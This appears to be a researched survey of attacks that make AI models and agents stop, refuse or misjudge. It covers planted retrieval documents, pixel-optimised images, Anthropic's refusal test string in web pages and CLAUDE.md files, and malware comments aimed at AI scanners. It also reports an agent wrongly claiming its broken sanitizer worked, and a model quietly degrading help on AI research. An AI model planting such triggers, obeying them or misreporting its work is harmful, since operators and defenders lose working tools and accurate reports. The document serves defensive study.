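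These attacks don't need a forbidden subject, but *Hoist with His Own Petard* uses one, which makes it the closest of these experiments to the trigger text in malware. The planted request comes with a copy of the user's question so that the system retrieves it, as in a blocker document. The attacker never has to query the model. GPT-4 declined 79% of the questions in one set, HotpotQA, and about 25% in each of two others. Seven other models declined 65% to 97% of the HotpotQA questions and 26% to 69% of the others. HotpotQA was probably an easy target, because the system had failed to answer 43% of its questions before the attack. The researchers excluded those questions, but many of the remaining answers may have relied on weak evidence.

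An attacker who has the embedding model's parameters can also make one text work against several questions. With 785 planted texts in a collection of over five million, GPT-3.5 declined 92% of 4,232 questions. Rewording the questions did not prevent refusals. The success rate of the simpler version of the attack went from 95% to 97%, probably because a request in plain language does not depend on an exact sequence of tokens. The planted texts had unusually high perplexity, which the researchers attributed to the clumsy join between the question and the request.

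Other work uses less obvious triggers. *SafeRAG* (2025), a benchmark for retrieval systems, includes planted safety warnings that falsely claim the evidence is badly distorted and the model should decline to answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent answers without causing refusals. Its planted documents invent conflicts between sources, so that the model discusses the subject fluently but never commits to an answer. This worked on more than 79% of questions, while outright failures to answer stayed below 15%. A harness that checks for refusals would miss most of these cases.

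### How MLLM-Refusal alters an image

A multimodal model takes images as well as text. An encoder turns each image into numbers, and a smaller component called a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside the question.

Shao and colleagues express their goal as a formula. Let x be the image, δ the change to it, R a stock refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help, and q a question. The method chooses δ to maximise

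the average of p(R | x + δ, q) over a set of sample questions, with |δ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value.

Here p is the probability that the model responds with R. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the limit stops any of them from changing by more than 8, which is hard to see. In each round, the method uses a few of the sample questions to calculate how every colour value affects the probability of refusal. It then nudges each value in the direction that raises the probability and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The calculation requires the model's parameters. Each image took about 46 minutes of GPU time to make when the attacker did not know what users would ask.

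In that case the attacker used 50 general questions of the kind people ask about any picture. The table shows how often four open models then refused real questions about the images, using 100 image-question pairs from each dataset. VQAv2 and GQA contain everyday scenes, TextVQA has pictures with writing in them, and CelebA has celebrities' faces.

| Model | VQAv2 | GQA | CelebA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
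| LLaVA-1.5 | 88% | 91% | 96% | 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 90% | 96% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 89% | 87% | 96% | 75% |
| InstructBLIP | 81% | 81% | 80% | 83% |

The refusal rate averaged 88%, and it rose only to 93% when the attacker knew the exact question. Images of faces had the highest rates, perhaps because safety training already makes models more likely to refuse questions about them. On LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate peaked at a pixel-change limit of 8, and the researchers think that larger changes fit the sample questions too closely.

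The models also refused 86% of questions that had nothing to do with the altered image. Agents keep old images in their context, so such an image could interfere with a later, unrelated step. However, the effect faded as a conversation grew. On LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate fell from 88% to around 70% over several rounds of the same question, and an agent's context is usually much longer than that.

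The altered images had almost no effect on models they were not made for. Refusal rates were near zero, with 8% among the highest. Shao and colleagues count this as a success because they imagine an AI company sabotaging its rivals' models without harming its own. It is a serious drawback for a website owner who wants to turn away every agent. In a test with ten questions, an image optimised for three models produced refusal rates of 80% to 90% on all three, but the fourth model, which it was not optimised for, still answered every question.

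### Noise, purification and retraining

Shao and colleagues tested three countermeasures on LLaVA-1.5, which answered 92% of questions correctly when the pictures were clean.

Adding random noise to every image cut the refusal rate from about 90% to almost zero, but accuracy on clean images fell to around 80%. A purification method called DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. One step cut refusals to below 20%, but accuracy fell to 82% and responses took 8% longer. Two steps nearly eliminated refusals, but accuracy fell to 78% and responses took 13% longer. The third countermeasure, adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on altered images, did worst. The model still refused about 60% of the time and became much less accurate. The training set had only 50 altered examples, so a larger set might give better results.

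The researchers conclude that these defences are inadequate because of their drawbacks. That seems too pessimistic about adding noise. A harness could add it only after a refusal, so the loss of accuracy would affect few requests. They did not test this approach, or an attacker who optimises the image to survive noise.

### Later work on images

Shi and colleagues adapted MLLM-Refusal to attack guardrails instead of the models behind them. The adapted attack made four guardrails reject between 55% and 69% of realistic requests, well below the rates for their own method. Their method also let an attacker choose which offence the guardrail reported. It made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless pictures as violent crime 81% of the time and as sex-related crime 80% of the time. A service could then wrongly record a violation against someone who uploaded an ordinary photograph, or suspend them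 for it.

*Leave My Images Alone* (2026) proposes that people protect their privacy by altering their photographs before posting them, so that open-weight models refuse to extract names or locations. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) made Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuse most harmless questions by putting the alteration in a border around the picture, but they too needed the model's parameters.

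There is little evidence on closed models. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) tested altered images on closed models, including GPT-5.1, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. The attack aimed to make models misdescribe a picture or produce nonsense, so it shows little about refusals.

### Altered pixels or readable text

An attacker could skip the optimisation and write something forbidden in the picture. This needs no access to the model, and the same picture could work on any model that reads text in images. Compression and resizing can weaken a pattern of tiny pixel changes but would do little harm to large lettering. But people can read the lettering too, and a harness could detect it by running ordinary text-recognition software before the model sees the picture.

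It is less clear how often readable text would cause a refusal. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) comes close to testing this by showing models pictures that contain a harmful or harmless written request and asking them only to describe the image. In an attack, the user would be asking about something else, and a capable model might mention the text and still answer the question. Guardrails may be more vulnerable, since Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which strongly unsafe content in either the picture or the text tended to make a guardrail reject the whole request. There seems to be no published refusal rate for text planted in a picture to block an unrelated question.

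No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested images designed to make screen-reading agents refuse. These agents work from screenshots, which makes an optimised image harder to use against them. In the MLLM-Refusal experiments, the model received the altered picture on its own, at a fixed size of 224 by 224 pixels. On a web page, the picture would fill only part of the screenshot, at a size and position that depend on the user's window, and the harness might shrink the screenshot before passing it to the model. The attacker would also need to know which model the agent runs on and, for the methods tested so far, have its parameters.

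## What a refusal does to an agent's run: Anthropic's test string

Most trigger text works only some of the time, which makes it hard to study what a refusal does to an agent. But until Anthropic disabled its test string, reportedly by May 2026, people could put it in a page or file and expect Claude to stop. Bloggers, Wikipedia editors and open-source developers did so, and some wrote about the results.

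### A string for testing refusals

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's guardrails can cut off an answer while the API is still streaming it (sending it a few words at a time). Originally, the only explanation the application got was the stop reason, and Anthropic told developers to write their own message for the user.

Software can easily mishandle a partial answer that arrives without an error, so developers needed a way to test for this. The security researcher Nick Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string let them do so on demand, without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic published the string in its documentation and suggested using it as a prompt.

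Antivirus companies have an equivalent in the EICAR file, a harmless file that their products flag by design so that customers can check that the scanner is on. clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, draws this comparison and points out where it fails: people run EICAR on their own machines, but a stranger can plant the refusal string for someone else's agent to find. (clawtom is itself an AI agent, and the post describes its own encounter with the string.)

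Frichette lists places where a stranger could put the string, including form fields, retrieved documents, error logs and chats that several people share. He regards this as a risk in how developers build applications, not a vulnerability in Claude. Anthropic's own documentation page on refusals contained the string, so an agent reading it could have stopped there.

### Why the refusals continued

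The harness sends the agent's history to the model at every step, so a trigger in that history is sent again each time. Suppose that at its twelfth step an agent opens a page containing the string. The harness saves the page in the history, as it does with every tool result, and the guardrail blocks the request. The thirteenth request also contains the page, so the guardrail blocks it too. If the user types "never mind, carry on", the harness adds those words after the page and sends everything again, and the guardrail blocks that request as well. Anthropic warned developers that refusals would continue until they removed or changed the turn that caused them.

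Frichette calls such an injection "sticky". The damage lasts longest in applications that store conversations and reload them, because one saved entry can break every future request until somebody finds it.

Refusals with ordinary causes persist in the same way. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from security researchers that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had suddenly begun to block their work. One of them, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. The guardrail could reject even a simple follow-up if anything earlier in the conversation had triggered it, and the researchers had to start again. These complaints were social media posts, not a controlled test, but they match the current documentation, where Anthropic still tells developers to reset the context after a refusal.

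Resetting an agent by clearing its whole history removes the trigger but can also erase hours of work. Removing only the turn that contains the trigger saves the work, but the harness has to identify that turn, and it may not be the latest one. In the example above, deleting "never mind, carry on" would leave the trigger in place.

Newer models make it more complicated for a harness to delete a poisoned web page. Claude's reasoning comes back to the harness in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the harness returns with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API for Claude Fable 5.2 now gives an error if a developer has changed anything that came before one of these blocks. The rule is meant to stop competitors from extracting the model's reasoning to train their own systems, but deleting a poisoned page also triggers it. A developer can opt to have the affected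 blocks dropped so that the request goes through. Anthropic advises anyone removing injected text to remove every thinking block after the text first appears. The agent can then continue, but without the reasoning it has done since it opened the page.

### How a run fails

In the simplest failure, the run stops without an error. A typical harness keeps running while the model's responses contain tool calls and stops when a response has none. A refusal usually contains no tool call, so a harness that doesn't check the stop reason treats the job as finished.

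Some of Anthropic's own products have made this mistake easy. In Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, a refused turn leaves the session idle, and the main stop reason can be "end_turn", the value for a normal finish. Developers have to check a second field to see the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons*, developers using the company's toolkit for building agents used to have to turn on partial streaming and search the stream by hand to detect a refusal. The toolkit now reports the stop reason directly.

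A harness can also fail by retrying too much. Many programs resend a request when they get an empty response, since the usual cause is a network fault. After a refusal, such a program keeps resending the request until it hits a limit, which uses up capacity that other jobs may need. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic did not charge for refusals that arrived before any output or count them against a customer's rate limits. It now counts all of them against rate limits and charges for those in three categories, including biology. A planted passage about dangerous biology could therefore cost an operator money on every retry, and more if the agent's context is long.

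The most serious failure may be a check that never ran but is recorded as complete. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik gives the example of an automated compliance review. A model reads a company's design document or source code and decides which tools should examine it next. One tool might compare it with company policy, and another might extract evidence. If the document contains the test string, perhaps in a footer or a pasted log, the model stops before choosing any tools, so no check runs and no evidence reaches the file. The record can still look like a normal completion, and Olejnik recommends marking the document "assessment incomplete" instead.

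Olejnik describes a design weakness, not an incident. His warning is plausible because Anthropic's bulk-processing service labels a refused request "succeeded" and records the refusal in the stop reason. A program that counts successes would report that it had reviewed every document.

Scheduled jobs combine several of these problems. Nobody is watching when the agent runs overnight, and monitoring that checks for errors doesn't detect the refusal. The next night, the agent opens the same page and stops again.

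### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small number of triggers can stop a large share of long tasks. If a fraction p of pages carry a trigger, every trigger causes a refusal and every refusal ends the task, an agent that reads n pages finishes with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 page in 200 contains a trigger and the agent has to read 100 pages, its chance of finishing is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The table shows how often it would finish at other rates.

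| Pages with a trigger | 10 pages read | 100 pages read | 500 pages read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 200 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |

These rates are made up for illustration, since there seems to be no published count of how many web pages carry triggers. The formula also assumes triggers are scattered at random, whereas a site owner who dislikes AI agents is likely to put one on every page. If 1 site in 200 does this and each task stays on a single site, 99.5% of tasks finish and the rest fail on the first page, even though the share of pages with a trigger may be the same as before.

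A task that compares many unrelated sites is closer to the random case. A task that reads the same 100 pages every night either finishes every time or fails every time, until someone changes a page or the harness.

### Web pages and code repositories

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who blogs as Aphyr, tried the string on web pages and described his attempts in an undated post, *Blocking Claude*. Claude often said it was downloading a page when it was reading a stored copy shared with other users, so a newly added string had no effect. He got around this by asking for addresses that Claude had not seen before.

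The other obstacle was formatting. The string had no effect on Claude in page headers or ordinary paragraphs, and stopped it only when placed inside an HTML code tag, which marks text as computer code. Kingsbury doesn't explain why. The software converting web pages to plain text may have inserted extra characters into the string, as some converters do with underscores, but left code unchanged. A reader commented that the string hadn't worked on his sites, where he hadn't used code tags.

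Kingsbury then put the string on every page of his blog, hoping to reduce the spam he was getting from language models. When he asked Claude about one of the pages, the app paused the chat and showed a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. He doesn't give the number of trials, and his results apply to one app at one time. Still, they show that planting the string in a page did not guarantee a refusal, because the string also had to be present after tools fetched and converted the page.

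Code repositories were a more promising place for the string. Coding agents look for instruction files with standard names, and Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md when a session begins. A string in that file enters the context before the agent does any work. When a reader asked Kingsbury about using the string in repositories, he suggested putting it in such a file.

The project no-agents.md (2025), for developers who want to keep AI agents out of their code, adopted the idea on 25 January 2026 by adding an optional CLAUDE.md to repel Claude. Until then it had offered a plain-language notice for AGENTS.md, an instruction file meant for any agent. One plugin for the wiki software DokuWiki has a copy of the CLAUDE.md that tells the agent to count the Rs in the test string, sleep for that many centuries and not engage after waking up. An agent unaffected by the string might still follow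 the joke instructions. Another DokuWiki plugin uses the plain notice, *Do not engage*, which tells agents to disregard any user who asks them to break its rules. That notice is an indirect prompt injection, so it works only if the model obeys it.

Other developers copied the string with little idea of what it would do. On the programming forum Hacker News, one commenter linked to a file containing it in a Sublime Text plugin's repository and added, "No clue if this is useful." The blogger cerement thought CLAUDE.md was the easiest place to put it, but knew of no equivalent for other companies' agents. These examples show that people adopted the string, but not how many agents it stopped. The no-agents.md maintainers offer "It also feels good" as another reason to use their approach, which they admit isn't airtight.

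Some Hacker News users thought that people who ignored a project's ban on AI deserved to have their tools stopped. Others objected that planted text would also stop someone who only wanted help understanding the code, or who was making their own version of it, as open-source licences allow. Neither a string nor a notice can distinguish these users from someone submitting unwanted AI-written changes.

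Harness developers could easily counter the test string, because software can find and replace fixed text. Clawdbot, an open-source assistant that people use through messaging apps, added a filter in January 2026 that replaced the opening part of the string before sending a user's message to Claude. The filter covered only the user's current message, so a string in a fetched web page or an old conversation would probably have got through.

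### The Wikipedia agent

The most detailed description of an outage comes from the agent it stopped. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and creating articles. When editors challenged it, it disclosed that it was an AI agent built on Claude. One editor posted the test string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages for each other.

The agent, writing as clawtom, says that its scheduled program fetched the talk page on every run and that every session then failed without an error message. The logs showed usage-policy violations, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong, so the first attempted fix was to remove its Wikipedia assignment. The sessions kept failing. The agent says finding the cause took twelve hours. Its operator changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model and cleared the program's saved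 context, which still held the string from earlier runs.

This is a single report by an interested party, written by a language model. The agent could not have observed what happened after its sessions ended, so it must have relied on logs or on its operator. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an outside account, confirms that an editor posted the string and the agent stopped responding, and that another editor's attempt less than a week later had no effect. The second editor looked through the operator's public code and found that it had changed between the two attempts. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* independently reports the ban.

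The silence doesn't prove that the string worked, because Wikipedia also blocked the account at about the same time. However, blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and this one did a few days later. Some editors suspected that a person was pretending to be an agent, and the operator had not answered The Wikipedian's questions. The software is also uncertain, since The Wikipedian names OpenClaw and clawtom names a different program, NanoClaw.

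The agent's description of the repair is less reliable. On 13 March, in clawtom's *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, it proposed a filter for all NanoClaw users and wrote that "the sanitizer" had caught the string on Wikipedia. A reviewer found that the proposed code had no effect because it returned the cleaned copy of each page under the wrong field name, so the model would still have received the original. The operator's separate change may have stopped the second attempt instead. The agent corrected the mistake the next day.

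The failed first repair is the part of the story that best fits other evidence. Taking away the Wikipedia assignment would stop new visits to the talk page but would not remove a copy already in the saved context. This is the result one would expect from Anthropic's documentation. The agent is the only source for the twelve hours and the details of the logs.

### Anthropic retires the string

According to a notice now on Frichette's page, Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026 and the string no longer worked. A Hacker News user who tried it on Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the model kept responding and could repeat the string. A version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation that uses Opus 4.7 in its examples no longer includes the string. Anthropic does not seem to have explained the change publicly.

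The copies of the test string left in blogs and repositories, and the one Frichette notes in a piece of malware, are now probably harmless to Claude. Developers have also lost a way to test refusals, because Anthropic's current guide to refusals offers no replacement for the string.

Retiring one string does not prevent similar accidents. The same Hacker News discussion was mainly about a commit message, the note programmers attach to a code change. When the message contained a snippet of data naming OpenClaw, some users found that Claude Code stopped after a one-word greeting. One saw his usage jump to 100% of his allowance, and another got an error saying he had run out of extra usage. Others could not reproduce the problem. The cause looked like a faulty billing check rather than a refusal, but text in a project's history had still stopped the agent.

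Some people want vendors to build in strings like this. In the discussion *Where are the token level LLM kill switches*, one participant argues that a secret string could help a company shut down a model running inside it without permission. Another asks what would happen if the string leaked and malware authors put it in their files. The proposed answer is for the harness to report a special stop reason, so that someone scanning for malware would know to remove the string or use a different model. That would make the interruption visible, but only if the harness checks for it.

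### Falling back to another model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave developers ways to continue after a block. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, another Claude model can usually answer a request that Fable 5 refuses, so the harness can send the same request to that model without first finding and removing the trigger.

At first, when Fable 5 detected certain requests to help develop advanced AI models, it gave less effective help without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. The change helped legitimate developers, whose harnesses can't recover from a block they can't detect. But visible safeguards also give attackers feedback. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’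 AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to make robust.

Developers can now set up fallback in three ways. The simplest is to add a setting to the request. If the model refuses, Anthropic's servers then pass the request to another model chosen for the type of refusal. In documentation from September onward, Fable's cybersecurity refusals go to Opus 4.8 and its biology refusals to Opus 5. Developers can also have Anthropic's programming toolkit resend the request, or write the retry themselves. Automatic switching is on by default in the Claude apps but off by default on the API, so the careless harnesses described above are still exposed.

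After a fallback, the flagged text is still in the history and would probably cause another refusal, so Anthropic's servers store which model answered for about an hour and send later requests in that conversation straight to it. In the apps, the conversation stays on the replacement model unless the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may cause another block if the original material is still in the conversation.

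Trigger text that once ended a task may now only move it to an older model. If fallback completed nine out of ten refused requests, the agent reading 100 pages, with a trigger on 1 page in 200, would finish about 95% of the time instead of 61%. Nine in ten is an assumption, because Anthropic says only that fallback usually works. Some of the finished tasks would also be done less well. An attacker might plant a trigger so that a less capable model inspects a file, although there seems to be no published test of this.

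There are several cases in which the refusal still reaches the harness:

- Requests for the model's private reasoning have no recommended fallback, so planted text that resembled one could still stop a run.
- The replacement model has its own guardrails and may refuse too. If it has reached its rate limit, the server returns the original refusal.
- Bulk requests can't use automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, and neither can Claude Haiku 5.5.
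- When an agent's tools make their own calls to a model, those calls need their own fallback setting.

Only a guardrail's block sets off the switch, so trigger text that produces a trained refusal would stop an agent as before.

Other developers have begun to build fallback into their harnesses. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, can resend a refused request to a list of other Claude models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records which model produced each response. Without that record, a researcher could attribute an older model's answers to the one under test. The option works only through Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, Inspect ignores it and displays a warning.

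## Malware samples that carry forbidden text

Malware authors were including text aimed at AI readers more than a year before anyone reported a sample with text about weapons. The early samples relied on verdict manipulation. Text meant to trigger a refusal came later and has not replaced verdict manipulation.

### FRUITSHELL and its imitators

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) traces the practice back to FRUITSHELL, a PowerShell script from January 2025. It is a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. Its author named variables after fruit to disguise how the script sets up the connection. Two comment lines at the top tell language models not to bother analysing the file because it only generates prime numbers,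 though the script contains no code that does this.

PowerShell ignores comments, so the two lines don't affect how the script runs. They matter only when software passes the file's text to a model. Like trigger text, the comment gives the model a reason to stop, but it does so by claiming that the file is safe. A model misled by the comment would report the file as a harmless maths script.

Other people copied the comment. Talos found the same wording in nine more scripts, by at least four actors, in the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many antivirus programs. None of the nine is a version of FRUITSHELL, so whoever wrote them took only the comment. The copies range from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL, which suggests that the trick appeals to more than just beginners.

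The comment was easy to copy because FRUITSHELL was publicly available, as Assured (2025) notes in a summary of Google's research on malware and AI. Google had also seen attackers using it. The copies are poor evidence that the comment works, though, because someone who pastes two lines from a public script may never have tested them.

Some malware authors wrote their own text. In June 2025 Check Point Research described a prototype that collects information about the victim's machine and sets up a proxy through the Tor anonymity network. Its author stored the planted text as a string inside the program, probably because compiling discards comments. In the string, the author tells the model to forget its instructions and report a specific result. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) described comment blocks, styled as notices to AI, that present abusive scripts as harmless.

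### A sample with Anthropic's test string

There is little evidence that malware authors also used Anthropic's test string. Frichette lists the technique as seen in the wild but cites only one report, on "vibe reversing" malware. He doesn't say how many samples contained the string or what happened when Claude read them.

The string would have had some advantages over prose. It fits on one line, contains nothing offensive, and, while it worked, made Claude refuse regardless of how a guardrail judged the subject. But it did not work on other companies' models. It also made the file look suspicious, since few legitimate programs would contain it, apart from those that test how software handles refusals.

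### The Hades packages

In June 2026 several security companies found text about weapons in Hades, the malware used in a large campaign against Python programmers. Hades is a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm, which steals credentials from programmers' computers and uses them to publish more infected packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* lists no attempt to evade AI scanners in the waves before Hades.

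Nobody can be sure who added the text. Zscaler attributes the earlier waves with high confidence to a group called TeamPCP. But on 12 May the group published the worm's complete source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so similarities in later code are weak evidence of a common author.

The attackers mainly targeted people who work in bioinformatics and AI. According to SC Media, the security company Socket found 37 infected files across 19 packages on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and another 23 package versions a day later. Some were new packages with names that resembled those of popular tools or suggested a use in AI, and others were infected versions of legitimate tools.

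*Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, covers six of the legitimate tools. Researchers use them for genomics, studying patients' traits and symptoms, and machine learning on networks of data. Most of these researchers work in universities and biotech companies, and many have access to clinical data, cloud accounts and shared computing clusters. The attackers stole publishing tokens from two or three of the packages' maintainers and uploaded all six infected versions in under a minute on 8 June.

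The packages are written in Python, but the payload is a JavaScript file named _index.js. Some versions launched it every time Python started, and others when a program imported the package. In both cases the malware downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run the file.

Raj's copy of _index.js, taken from a package called ensmallen, is about 5.4 million bytes long. Lines 1 to 99 are a single block comment containing a fake classified briefing, with a claim that the model's safety rules no longer apply and a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. All the executable code is on line 101.

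The comment has no effect when the malware runs, because Bun skips JavaScript block comments. The payload would steal the same passwords if someone deleted the first 99 lines. A language model receives the file as plain text, so nothing makes it skip the comment.

The attackers hid an encrypted program on line 101 behind a simple letter-substitution cipher. They could not hide the comment in the same way, because a guardrail is unlikely to react to text it can't read. Fetterman points out that all planted text of this kind has to be in plain language and is therefore always detectable.

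Cohen thinks the comment was deliberately put first so that a scanner reading the file in order would stop before reaching any code. The file's size may be another reason. Several million characters of disguised code are probably too much for most models to take in at once, so a scanner might send a model only the beginning, and the comment could make up much of that.

The comment was also one of the easiest defences in the payload to add. Raj found code that checks for well-known security products, quits on computers set to Russian, and shuts down a monitoring tool used on build servers. The malware also sends traffic to a nonexistent address on Anthropic's domain to look like ordinary use of Claude.

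### What the Hades comment was for

Socket, Endor Labs and JFrog agree that the comment was meant for AI tools but describe its purpose differently. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's list of possible effects: the model could refuse, become confused, have its context polluted with irrelevant text, or make a judgement before it reaches the malware. Socket expected these effects only in "weak pipelines" that pass the start of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. SC Media reports that Socket considered a refusal the likely aim.

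Raj treats the comment as padding that pollutes the part of the file AI tools and other scanners see first. Cohen thinks the malware's author wanted no verdict at all. His sample seems to come from npm, because the payload ran through npm's installation hook in a package that claimed to contain only type definitions. If so, the attackers were using such text on both registries.

StepSecurity, which makes the monitoring tool that the malware shuts down, gives a conflicting account. It describes the text at the top of _index.js as an order to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and produce a safe report. Zscaler repeats this description and mentions a safety refusal only as another way a scanner could fail.

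StepSecurity and Raj both wrote about version 0.8.101 of ensmallen, and they disagree about the package's Python startup code as well as the comment. Raj found that the startup code was unchanged and that a compiled component launched the payload. StepSecurity found a disguised line in the startup code. They may have examined different files, since the attackers used several delivery methods.

The evidence that the text was meant to cause a refusal is stronger. Socket, Endor Labs and JFrog all describe text about weapons, which would not persuade a model that a file is clean. The full text could still include both a refusal trigger and an instruction to call the file clean, because attackers sometimes combine the two. The difference matters to anyone who runs a scanner, because training a model to ignore orders in outside text would help against the comment that StepSecurity describes but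 not against a guardrail's block.

Whatever the comment was for, it did not hide the packages for long. Endor Labs had all six quarantined within 30 minutes of publication. Cohen says the signs that gave away JFrog's sample, such as an installation hook in a package that should not have needed one, could be found without a language model.

Stolen data began to arrive in the attackers' GitHub account about 20 minutes after they published the packages, so the malware had run on somebody's computer. This doesn't mean that an AI scanner had approved it, because people could install the packages as soon as they appeared on PyPI, scanned or not.

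Socket's discoveries also do not prove that AI scanners can cope with the comment. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether Socket's AI scanner had got past it in a package called langchain-core-mcp, but the scanner would not have found the comment there. That package contained only a loader, which searched the computer for a copy of _index.js installed some other way.

Later that month, *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on Gaslight, a program that tries to trick AI-assisted analysis into showing errors. A scanner that treated the errors as real might also give no verdict, and a harness that checks only for refusals could miss this failure.

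### GuardBreaker

ESET found a script with a comment containing a request for help with a nuclear weapon. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used the script in the early stages of an attack on a specific target in Ukraine. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker, and Markovic (2026) covered it on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*.

The script is written in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. It downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a loader that only UAC-0099 uses, which then brings in more malware. As in Hades, the comment does nothing when the script runs. ESET thinks the group added the comment to trigger an AI code scanner's guardrail, so that the scanner would stop before it reached the malicious part.

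ESET infers from the comment that UAC-0099 thought the target's defences might include an AI system. The group's other recent attacks support this, because they checked whether the victim's computer was running analysis tools such as IDA, which takes programs apart, and Wireshark, which records network traffic, so the group evidently considers who might inspect its malware. But the comment doesn't show that this target had an AI scanner, or that the group knew of one. UAC-0099 could have added the comment as a precaution, or copied the idea from coverage of Hades.

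GuardBreaker adds an example from a targeted operation by an established group to those from mass attacks on package registries. It is only one script, and ESET doesn't report how any scanner responded to it.

### Refusals and clean verdicts

The table lists the apparent aim of each sample.

| Malware | Date of sample or report | Planted text | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | January 2025 | Claim that the script generates prime numbers | Clean verdict |
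| Check Point's prototype | June 2025 | New orders and a dictated result | Clean verdict |
| Scripts described by Cloudflare | April 2026 | Notice that the code is safe | Clean verdict |
| Hades | June 2026 | Request about biological and nuclear weapons | Refusal (StepSecurity: clean verdict) |
| Gaslight | June 2026 | Prompts hidden in the program | Errors in the analysis |
| GuardBreaker | August 2026 | Request about a nuclear weapon | Refusal |
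| "Vibe reversing" malware | Undated | Anthropic's test string | Refusal |

All the dated samples designed to trigger a refusal come from the summer of 2026. Stricter guardrails may have made refusals a more attractive target, and models may have become harder to manipulate into labeling malware as safe. With so few cases, though, the timing could also reflect what security companies happened to look for.

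### Eighty-four samples

Fetterman gives the best available figure for the scale of the practice. Talos has confirmed 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contain ordinary-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. They belong to four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The definition covers orders to report a file as clean as well as text that provokes a refusal, so the samples with trigger text may be fewer than 84. The figure also leaves out Hades and GuardBreaker, so it is not a full count of malware with planted text.

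Talos's search method also affects the number. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit that works entirely from metadata, including text extracted from files, records of their sandbox behavior and antivirus labels. It uses up to 24 filters to find malware connected with AI, and one of them looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Large searches are practical because researchers don't need to download or run the files, but a match shows only that the text is present.

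This filter could also miss some trigger text. FRUITSHELL's comment is easy to find because it addresses AI systems by name, but a guardrail might react just as strongly to a plain paragraph about weapons addressed to nobody. If the filters miss such paragraphs, the count will overstate how common verdict manipulation is relative to trigger text.

A sample in a collection like this may never have reached a victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, checked its dataset of malware linked to AI in various ways and found 12 samples on computers that the company's software protects. The 12 belonged to five families, including the FunkSec ransomware and an infected AI application. None of the five is in the table.

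The samples show that planting text takes little effort. An attacker can copy two lines from a public script without changing how the malware works or knowing which scanner will read it. Fetterman describes the technique as low-effort but inconsistent, since even the best versions steered the result in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of Talos's test runs. The main drawback for the attacker is that the text gives defenders something to search for, because few ordinary programs contain instructions telling an AI not to analyse them.

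### No confirmed defeat of a scanner

No public report appears to name a scanner in real use that any of these samples defeated. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (September 2026) noted that reports on GuardBreaker named no model or security product that the technique had bypassed, and no confirmed case seems to have emerged since. Some coverage has suggested otherwise. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* says scanners skip the Hades payload, but the article says only that the comment might stop cursory checks.

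The absence of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no scanner has let malware through after refusing to analyse it, because such a failure is difficult to document. Confirming one would require a record of the refusal and evidence that it caused the system to let the file through. A scanner that lets files through when its analysis fails may record only that it found nothing, and a company that discovered the failure might prefer not to publish it.

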